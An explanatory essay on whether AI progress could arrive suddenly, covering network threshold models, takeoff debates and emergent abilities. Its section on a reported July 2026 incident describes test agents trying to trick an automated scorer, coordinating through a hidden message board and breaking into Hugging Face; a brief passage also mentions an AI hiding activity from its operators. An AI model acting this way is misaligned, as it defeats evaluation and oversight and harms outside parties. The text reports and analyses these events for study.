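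At every time step each node loses a fraction γ of its activity and sends its neighbours an amount equal to α times that activity. In the paper's notation,

A(N) = C(N) + (1 − γ)A(N − 1) + αRA(N − 1)

where A(N) lists the activity of every node at step N, C(N) is the input from outside, and R sets how each node's output is divided among its neighbours. If every active node has at least one link, adding up the whole network gives

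new total = input + (1 − γ + α) × old total

With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.8 and the total settles at 5 times the input. With α = 0.48 and γ = 0.52, it settles at 25 times the input. When α equals γ, the multiplier is 1 and the total never settles. If α is greater than γ, the total grows at an accelerating pace.

Shrager and colleagues built networks of 100 nodes, placed the links at random, fed a constant input to one node and averaged the results of 25 trials. In two experiments they set α at 0.6 and γ at 0.4, so that activity could grow, and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. The share of active nodes rose smoothly, because 100 nodes are too few to produce a sharp bend in the curve. But the results varied most from trial to trial, relative to their average, at about 50 links. Each link has two ends, so 50 links among 100 nodes is an average of one per node, which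 is exactly the threshold the theory predicts.

In the other two experiments, the researchers fixed the number of links, at 20 in one and 70 in the other, and raised the ratio of α to γ from 2/3 to 1.5. In both, total activity rose sharply at a ratio of 1. The network always settled below that ratio, while above it activity kept growing until it hit a cap the researchers had set.

The two predicted transitions do occur, at least in this kind of program. Activity can reach distant parts of the network when there are many links, and it grows without limit when the influence along those links is strong enough.

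The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether such a change would come as a surprise. Near the thresholds, the networks varied more between trials and took longer to settle. Both are warning signs, and the researchers used the variation to locate the transition. But they also cautioned that features of this kind are hard to notice in small systems and can dominate large ones. An engineer who tested 100 devices might see a gentle curve and wrongly expect the same from a million.

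However, although more concepts became active when these networks crossed the threshold, the networks didn't get better at finding relevant ones, and probably got worse. The program is supposed to pick out a few concepts from many, which it can't do if "dog" activates everything.

### From connection to competence

Connections alone do little, as artificial neural networks show. An untrained network produces nonsense, but after training the same network may translate languages. Ordinary training changes only the strengths of the connections and adds no new ones.

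Digital Gaia lacks a process that would select useful arrangements of its parts and discard the rest, as evolution and learning did for brains. The simplicity of parts like thermostats is not the obstacle, because neurons and the multiplications inside a neural network are fairly simple too.

Chance is a poor substitute for selection. Suppose a mesh has 100 switches, each on or off, and only one of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations makes it good at AI research. Random changes would almost certainly never find that combination. If each correct switch made the mesh slightly better, and something kept the improvements, a hundred trials would be enough. Selection works best when it can build on partial successes like these, but they would also give somebody a chance to notice the mesh improving before it became good at AI research.

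That argument is not conclusive. The early steps might improve the mesh at a dull job that nobody thinks of as intelligence, such as saving electricity, and the last few steps might then matter far more than the first ninety.

In one application of Huberman and Hogg's theory, crossing a threshold does improve performance. A program searches a tree of possibilities, such as moves in a game, and uses a rule of thumb to discard bad branches. If each position offers b moves and a wrong move survives the rule with probability p, then z = bp has the same role as k or c. Luu explains that the work grows in proportion to the search's depth when z is below 1 and exponentially when z is above 1.

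Suppose each position allows 10 moves and the solution is 100 moves deep. If the rule lets through 11 per cent of wrong moves, z is 1.1, and the formulas give about 680,000 positions to examine. If it lets through 9 per cent, z is 0.9 and the program examines about 465. Improving the rule by two percentage points therefore cuts the number of positions examined by a factor of roughly 1,500.

In this example, a small change had a disproportionate effect on competence, which lends some support to Vinge's lines about the laboratory. It gives much less support to the idea that a network could wake as a whole, because the program already had a goal and a rule of thumb that removed 89 per cent of the wrong moves, and somebody had to build in both.

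### Replacing the thermostats with agents

Recent versions of the network argument start with parts that are already capable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents (AI models that run in a loop with tools). Each agent would fall short of general intelligence, but their complementary skills would add up to it, much as a company can do things that no single employee can. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts with agents that each have general intelligence and might together form a superintelligent organisation. Both are proposals, and neither requires the change to be sudden.

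A theory from September 2026 offers a possible threshold. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models agents that meet in pairs and choose either to go or to defer. If both go, each gets −1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't tell who should go end up choosing at random and average 2.5, so the population does better if it develops roles.

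In the model, each agent carries a record of its past behaviour, which others can partly read. They use it to guess who will go, and acting on the guess strengthens the record. The "loop gain" of this feedback is the product of how long the records last, how well the agents process what they read, how clearly the signal reaches them, and how strong the shared conventions are. When the gain passes 1, the feedback grows and the population splits into leaders and followers.

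Because the gain is a product, changing one factor can be enough to push it above 1. If the gain is 0.9 and the company running the platform makes the signal 20 per cent clearer, it becomes 1.08. The agents themselves have not changed, and testing them one at a time would have shown nothing unusual. This is probably the best theoretical case for an unexpected change in a network after routine engineering. When there are many kinds of role to develop, Puelma Touzel finds that they may appear one after another or in avalanches that arrive without warning. But he argues that anyone who measured the pattern of correlations among the agents' records could tell beforehand which to expect.

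The model also differs from a mesh of thermostats because its agents interpret signals and choose good replies, and because conventions that bring in more resources grow stronger, which is a form of selection. The agents gain better coordination in a simple game, but it remains to be seen whether real agents behave this way.

### Two million agents on one website

Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, offers a large but messy test. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for collective intelligence there in the spring of 2026, when the site had more than two million agents. They count a group as collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member working alone.

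The researchers planted agents that looked like ordinary participants but posted tasks. The hardest tasks were exam questions at the limit of what leading models could answer. Others required agents to combine information scattered across several comments, and the easiest required little more than counting in turn.

The agents did badly at all three levels. Their joint answers to the exam questions were far worse than those of single leading models. Most posts in the counting task got no reply. When agents engaged with scattered information, they often combined it correctly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was how rarely and superficially agents responded to each other.

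Moltbook had many connections. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site's first eight months, reports about 185,000 active agents, 4 million posts and 19 million comments, or roughly a hundred comments per active agent. Many of those comments must have gone to the same few accounts, or gone unread, but a random graph forms a large connected cluster once its nodes average more than one link each. In the terms of the 1987 experiment, Moltbook seems to have had plenty of links but very little influence along them.

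Better interaction between agents would not be enough if the agents were poor at the task. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested groups of 16 agents that searched simulated landscapes for the highest point over 15 rounds. Groups of standard language-model agents got near the peak in 25 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the difficulty. Groups using a variant of these agents did so in 62 to 76 per cent. Groups of agents that used a statistical search method did better by the fifth round than the best language-model groups did by the fifteenth.

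### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves on a scale nobody had planned and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access.

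They communicated through an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI had provided so that they could install tools. The practice had begun two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own. The report gives these dates:

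| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the store offline after heavy agent activity crashes it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
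| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the attack a week after the attack ended. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The public first heard of the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI described it at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

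METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did together. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so some of their finer estimates are rough.

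Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the test. That gave them a common aim, to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. The agents developed signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest.

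METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It cautioned in a footnote that the difficulty of the milestones was hard to judge without further experiments and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them.

The attack began as a search for clues about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release data they shouldn't have. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and that single useful message led hundreds of agents to drop what they were doing and join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a whole network changing at once.

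The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can produce collective behaviour that nobody designed, and that the people running them can fail to recognise it. OpenAI describes the work as routine testing. Some of its staff had seen the earlier board, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise its significance. An investigator who studied the attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about being surprised by what the team found.

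The attack is poor evidence that inert parts can wake, because the agents involved were not inert. Thermostats connected through the same store would not have attacked anything. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model, and OpenAI was testing them because it already thought they might be good at breaking into computers. The internal model had also been trained while the earlier message board existed, so its agents may have learned to look for one.

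The group was also some way from superhuman. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to every task. They held back because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, and attacked another company in the attempt, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set it up.

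The collaboration also didn't become self-reinforcing in the way an intelligence explosion requires. The agents built better tools and shared them, but they didn't improve the models they ran on. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended and the attack's main coordinators stopped. The investigators couldn't determine why the runs ended.

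## The argument that progress will be gradual and visible

In both of Vinge's scenarios, machines go from unremarkable to superhuman with very little in between. Gradualists may expect just as much change in the end, but they think it will arrive in steps small enough that nobody in the field could mistake the last systems before an intelligence explosion for inert ones.

### Many small insights

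The economist Robin Hanson put this case to Vinge directly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on a mailing list.

Hanson mostly attacked the claims about speed. He described an argument that he thought some people had in mind, in which an artificial engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter, uses the extra intelligence to do so again, and finds each improvement exactly as hard as the last. If the first improvement takes a month, the time for all the improvements that will ever follow adds up to

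1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in under eight and a half years. The result depends entirely on the difficulty staying constant. If each improvement is 1 per cent harder than the one before, every improvement takes a month and the engineer gains a steady 1 per cent a month. If each is 2 per cent harder, the gains come more and more slowly.

Hanson thought improvements would get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Computers had been making engineers far more capable for decades. Yet Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every couple of years, had not sped up, because the engineers' design problems had also become harder.

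In the mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson questioned a calculation by Yudkowsky in which computers as intelligent as people take two years to double computer speeds, then one year on the faster machines, then six months, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time for computer speeds had not shrunk to match. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario, but that the human rate of progress is no longer a guide once machines affect the speed of research.

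Hanson's other point, which bears more directly on surprise, is that the history of AI shows the importance of "lots of little insights" that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. Yudkowsky expected a few big wins instead. If a field advances through about 100 small insights a year, arriving at random, its progress will be within 10 per cent of the average in roughly seven years out of ten. If it makes the same average progress through an average of one large insight a year, also at random, about 37 per cent of years will bring no progress and 26 per cent will bring at least twice the average. Small insights also tend to be spread over many teams, so one laboratory's lucky experiment adds only a little to what everyone already has.

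John Clark, another participant, asked what would happen if the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why it should. His argument is still limited to how AI emerges. If the field advances through small insights, powerful AI is unlikely to emerge suddenly, but progress could still become explosive afterwards if machines began finding those insights a thousand times faster.

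Vinge didn't defend his view of the timing in detail. He said betting would be foolish, but he ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems first, though seven years later he used embedded networks to illustrate a soft takeoff. He put no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. His four outcomes didn't include AI built in a laboratory, although he thought it had a high chance of leading to a hard takeoff if it happened. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed and wouldn't argue for them.

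Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

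Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky claimed that events had refuted Hanson. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, the language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. All three had shocked people who expected smooth progress in each separate field. Hanson's forecast that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains has certainly become less plausible. But Yudkowsky admitted that his own predictions for 2015 to 2020 had also been wrong, because AI had moved even further from Hanson's expectations than he had predicted.

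### Somebody builds a slightly worse one first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he started from the observation that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself. He concluded that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will probably have one that is merely very powerful, and it will already be transforming the world.

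He backed this up with an argument about money. If a group can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another group could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it. Somebody would have done so, because it would have brought six months of enormous profits.

Christiano also made a testable prediction that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. He was therefore predicting that growth will average 19 per cent a year for four years before it reaches 100 per cent a year.

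Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this. Yudkowsky described an AI system, much like Vinge's catatonic models, that only starts working after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between a network's layers) or a better rule for the learning rate. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it doesn't happen to the best systems in the world, because their builders have already made the easy fixes.

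The best single answer to Vinge's 1993 lines is probably that competition uses up the gains people know how to look for. A student who gets a useless network working by changing a setting has only caught up with everyone else. The answer is incomplete, because experts can't make an easy fix that nobody has thought of. Even the best laboratories lacked batch normalisation before somebody invented it.

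Christiano also considered when AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI. Suppose that human researchers double the capability of AI systems every year. AI systems that would need fifty years to do this by themselves hardly affect the pace. Once they have improved enough to do it in about a year, they contribute as much as the humans. Christiano asked why AI systems would overtake human researchers only when they could double their own capability in ten seconds, since they would already have done so when doubling took them a year. He expected a takeoff to follow something like a year after that point, rather than weeks.

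Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could draw that graph. He didn't know what its vertical axis would measure, and he asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also rejected Christiano's related claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He thought the claim relied on an unstated assumption that "before" meant "five years before", when it might mean five days. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards. He estimated that the equivalent interval for AI would be about a month.

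### How much a precursor has to accomplish

Yudkowsky granted that every powerful machine has precursors. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. He guaranteed that after even the fastest takeoff, somebody would find earlier systems that pointed the way. But he denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have anything like 95 per cent of the effect, or even 10 per cent. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not prototypes that flew 80 per cent slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

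He also gave reasons why a precursor might have little visible effect on the economy. Regulators could take years to approve what it makes possible. He thought designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because nearly all the delay comes after the design. An AI that could hide most but not all of its activity from its operators would also have a reason to wait.

These examples are strong evidence against the claim that impact always rises smoothly. They are weaker evidence that AI will behave like Bitcoin, because Yudkowsky chose them for their sudden jumps. His point about precursors also weakens any appeal to history, including his own. If people can always find a precursor afterwards, finding one doesn't show that progress was gradual, so the two sides need to agree on a measurement before the event.

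Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions, and they discussed Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code. Christiano predicted that its value would start small, perhaps climbing quickly to something under $10 million a year, and would then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would surprise him much, and that he might bet against Christiano's forecast. They couldn't agree on terms for a bet. Christiano complained, reasonably, that someone who makes no predictions can't claim later that events proved him right.

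They also disagreed about what the gap between chimpanzees and people implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a few simple changes could greatly improve their ability at both. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it opened one, but a company that cared about profit would already have one. AI developers care a great deal about making their systems useful, so they should leave few such simple improvements unmade. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design produced something vastly more general. AI researchers might come across such a design too.

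Christiano seems right that developers will look harder for useful abilities than evolution did. That should make the largest gaps rarer, though developers can't close a gap that nobody knows about. Though he is called a gradualist, Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In the 2021 discussion he named some conditions that would make one more likely. People might refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then change their minds, which would release several years of delayed progress at once. Or investment might jump from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

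### Building one on purpose

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has argued that nobody builds such a machine by accident. Experience with complicated machines supports this. An airliner needs thousands of parts to work together, and its engineers get there through years of tests, mostly on aircraft that nearly work. The essay *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* describes the automaton that suddenly "wakes up" as a science fiction convention and expresses doubt that many serious thinkers believe in anything so simple.

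Yudkowsky partly agrees with this argument. He wrote in 2021 that he had never expected AGI to be a side effect of other work, because it is easier to build on purpose than by accident. But he expected deliberate work to produce a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, which could still surprise everyone outside the laboratory. Vinge had imagined a hard takeoff starting by accident in his 1993 writing, but by 2008 he also expected it to come from deliberate research.

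The comparison with an airliner is also imperfect, because engineers choose every part of an aircraft, whereas AI developers choose the settings and the data, and training produces the abilities. A company trying to build a better coding assistant might find that it had also built a competent AI researcher. Brooks's argument is therefore strong against the idea that a superhuman mind could appear in a spreadsheet, but much weaker against the idea that an AI project could produce a more capable system than its builders intended.

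### How often technologies jump

Both sides hand-pick their examples, and with enough examples to choose from, one can support any conclusion. AI Impacts tried to do better by asking how often technologies of any kind jump ahead of their past trends, and then whether AI has some feature that should make it an exception.

In 2007, the strength of chess programs jumped by only a little over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. When AI Impacts published its review of AGI, it had verified around five jumps of more than about ten years, knew of several other likely cases, and had not finished looking.

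A handful of cases shows that large jumps happen, but gives only a rough idea of how often. To estimate the rate, we also need to know how many trends had no jump and how researchers chose the trends they examined. The size of a jump also depends on judgement, because a researcher has to decide how the old trend would have continued. For example, fitting a straight line or an upward curve to the same chess ratings can give quite different estimates of the jump's size.

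The count also excludes every case in which a measure rises from zero. The world's first scooter, for example, took the number of scooters from none to one, a trivial change that this method would count as infinitely many years of progress. The exclusion matters here because Vinge's catatonic models are at zero almost by definition. AI Impacts deals with such cases separately. A new technology can start high on some measure, as the first aeroplane did when it was built 40 feet wide without a series of tiny ones before it. But if the measure is important, people will usually have been pursuing the same goal by other means. An AI with a wholly new ability that could revolutionise the economy would also cause a jump in an older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, and jumps in measures like that are rare.

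One argument AI Impacts considers for treating AGI as an exception is that developers could run a huge number of copies of the first AGI as soon as they had it, which is the main danger in a hardware overhang. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A better audio player can be put on millions of machines at once, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse player. Copying can make an existing jump bigger but cannot create one. By the same reasoning, a thousand spare computers are alarming only if the program they run is much better than whatever ran on them before.

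Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea that somebody will find all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple ideas, yet large jumps are still rare. On self-improvement, it similarly replies that feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough or long enough to dominate anything. It grants that a sufficiently fast loop would feel much like a discontinuity to the people living through it, even if each step were only a little quicker than the last.

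AI Impacts concludes that no argument it has examined justifies thinking a large discontinuity is more likely around AGI than for technologies in general, where such discontinuities are very rare. It calls the question open and notes that many people who have thought about it disagree. An important gap in the evidence is that AI Impacts had not looked closely at recent progress in AI or checked the claim that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning several board games, was itself a large jump.

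A low average across all technologies may also hide a difference between young and mature ones. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said that his view predicts larger gains where people have spent little. He explained AlphaGo this way, because individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory took up the problem. Even then, he thought, the program was only a few years ahead of the trend. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, so much money will be going into it that nobody could get ahead this way again.

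Yudkowsky answered that the money might go to the wrong place. The decisive system could come from an outlying branch of the field that is still young despite the industry's age, where one company invests a billion dollars before anyone else has invested a hundred million. Christiano thought this unlikely because the same methods tend to be useful for everything. The disagreement matters a good deal for Vinge's scenario, because the areas where a routine change could have a startling result are the ones few people have explored.

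### Continuous, slow and predicted

People often use "gradual" to mean three things at once. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the past trend would suggest. It is slow if it takes a long time. It is predicted if someone said beforehand, with good reason, roughly what would happen and when. Most arguments for gradualism support only the claim that progress will be continuous.

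Here is an example of continuous progress that ends up taking weeks. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano imagined AI doing more and more of the research on AI, so that the time needed to double its capability falls from twelve months to six and then to three. Suppose the halving continues:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4 |
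| 3 | 3 months | 8 |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 16 |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 32 |
| 6 | 11 days | 64 |
| 7 | 6 days | 128 |

The table shows no sudden jumps, yet all the doublings after the fifth fit into about three weeks. Taken literally, the series reaches infinity after two years, so something would have to interrupt it, perhaps a shortage of chips or the rising difficulty Hanson describes. If the interruption came late enough, the last doublings would count as a hard takeoff by any ordinary definition. An attentive observer would still have had well over a year to notice the doubling time shrinking.

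Mathematicians call growth of this kind hyperbolic. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes it as "continuous, but fast" and says that world output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits such a curve. On a graph covering millennia, the Industrial Revolution looks sudden, although it continues the earlier trend. The essay attributes to Christiano the view that AI is another, faster step along the curve. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's "slow" takeoff happens much faster than any mainstream view allows.

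Economic statistics might not show even a continuous takeoff until quite late. The blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this objection to Christiano's test, and a commenter on the post worked out how fast AI output can grow before his prediction fails. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI adds its own output on top. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 units to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before AI reached 100 units, it was producing about 1, so the total rose from 101 to 200 over those four years. That is almost exactly a doubling, and ordinary human growth would complete it, so Christiano's prediction just holds.

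If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the prediction fails. World output doubles in the year that AI goes from 50 units to 200, after growing by only half over the previous four years. Yet AI improved at a constant rate in both cases. Measuring what AI can do instead of what it earns avoids this problem. A report for Open Philanthropy does this by estimating the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

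Whether progress is gradual is a separate question from whether anyone predicts it. Fermi's pile started abruptly, but he forecast the start days ahead. Astral Codex Ten describes the opposite case, in which gradual progress surprises people. A hypothetical AI's effective IQ starts close to zero and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-rate journal about an apparent improvement on a test. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Later historians who knew the right measure would draw a smooth curve that nobody had at the time.

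*AGI is not a milestone* makes a much stronger gradualist claim than Christiano, who expects an upheaval within a few years. It argues that no threshold of ability is particularly significant, that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world, and that even its long-term effect on the economy is uncertain. This implies that AI could pass the level people have been waiting for without anyone being able to say when it happened.

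## Whether abilities appear suddenly during training

Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from history, but researchers can test part of Vinge's claim by training models. If "all our previous models were catatonic" describes something real, an ability should sometimes appear with little warning, perhaps when a laboratory trains a larger model or trains the same model for longer.

Recent experiments show that some narrow abilities do appear suddenly during training, and that the timing depends heavily on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that models built and trained in the same way could finish with or without an ability, depending only on the random numbers they started from. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that language models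 acquired abilities abruptly, at points in training that varied from run to run. Both papers bear on an older dispute over whether such jumps are real or result from how people score the tests.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

The dispute began when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper gathered published results for five families of language models and plotted each model's score against the computing power used to train it. In the main examples, each prompt contained a few solved problems and a new one for the model to solve.

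On eight kinds of task, the scores stayed near the level of random guessing across the smaller models and then rose well above it. Some of the cases were:

| Task | Model family | Size at which scores rose (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion |
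| Whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last case is the most like Vinge's. GPT-3 was inert at comparing word meanings, doing no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size with a bidirectional design, which can use the words after each point in a text as well as those before it. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and more computing power, so a routine increase in scale was enough where experts had suspected that a new idea was needed.

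The change was routine but large. PaLM's scores jumped between the version with 62 billion weights and the version with 540 billion. Nobody had trained the models in between, so a steady rise over that range would look the same as a sudden one.

Wei and colleagues also noted that many of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers, which could make steady improvement look like a jump. On six of the tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer was already rising among small models whose test scores were close to chance. They didn't think this explained all the jumps, since some came on multiple-choice tests, where there are no intermediate steps to get partly right.

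### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains most of the jumps. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit. Suppose that a model with N weights gets each token right with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer needs L correct tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors aren't really independent, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

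Here is the same arithmetic for a task that takes ten correct steps in a row:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50 to 80 per cent adds 11 percentage points to the chance of finishing the task. Raising it from 80 to 95 per cent, half as large a gain, adds another 49. Steady progress in the share of correct steps would therefore appear as a long stretch of almost no finished tasks, followed by a rapid rise.

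Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required every digit to be right, arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted how many symbols in the same answers needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. They also asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest models beat chance. Short tests can miss such slight ability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

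They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that supplied many of the claimed jumps. More than 92 per cent of these jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option highest. This doesn't show that every jump would vanish under a different rule. The researchers could check this for one model family, LaMDA, and its jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when they scored the probabilities the model gave to each option. They also produced a new "emergent ability" in a network that reconstructs images, by defining success strictly enough.

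This was a good reason to distrust graphs of test scores, but it doesn't remove the surprise that Vinge described, because often only the finished task matters. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, and an AI system that completes nine tenths of an experiment still needs a person to finish it. If a laboratory needs a model to do a ten-step job unaided, the rise in its success rate from 0.1 to 60 per cent changes what the laboratory can do with it.

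A modest change to the software around the model can have the same effect. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and its engineers add a checker that catches every mistake and allows one more attempt. If the second attempt is as good as the first, accuracy per step rises to 99 per cent, and the chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35 to 90 per cent without any change to the weights.

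The scoring argument does show that anyone who had measured the right steps could have avoided the surprise. Measuring them is easy in addition, where the steps are digits, but it's much less clear what the steps are in a job like designing a better training method, or how to score them.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during training, using MMLU, the exam with 57 subjects, and a Chinese equivalent. Performance began to rise only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the researchers scored the model's probabilities instead of counting right answers. The jump may only reflect the model learning the test format. Zhao and colleagues note that MMLU scores jump after a model learns how to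 answer in multiple-choice format, which would make it look as if the model had learned 57 subjects at once.

### Runs that differ only by luck

Most of these graphs show one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues thought this had misled both sides, so they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

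In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. The smallest networks all failed. At three layers and above, the networks fell into two groups, some handling the longer sums well and others hardly at all. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size.

The most common result at each model size stayed low and then jumped, because it switches as soon as successes outnumber failures. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size will usually get results close to the most common ones and see a jump. By chance, it might instead see a smooth rise, or an ability that appears at one size and is missing at the next.

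The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's error on its worst digit, which can't jump unless the model's own probabilities do. So each network really had either learned the method or failed to, while the odds of learning it changed smoothly.

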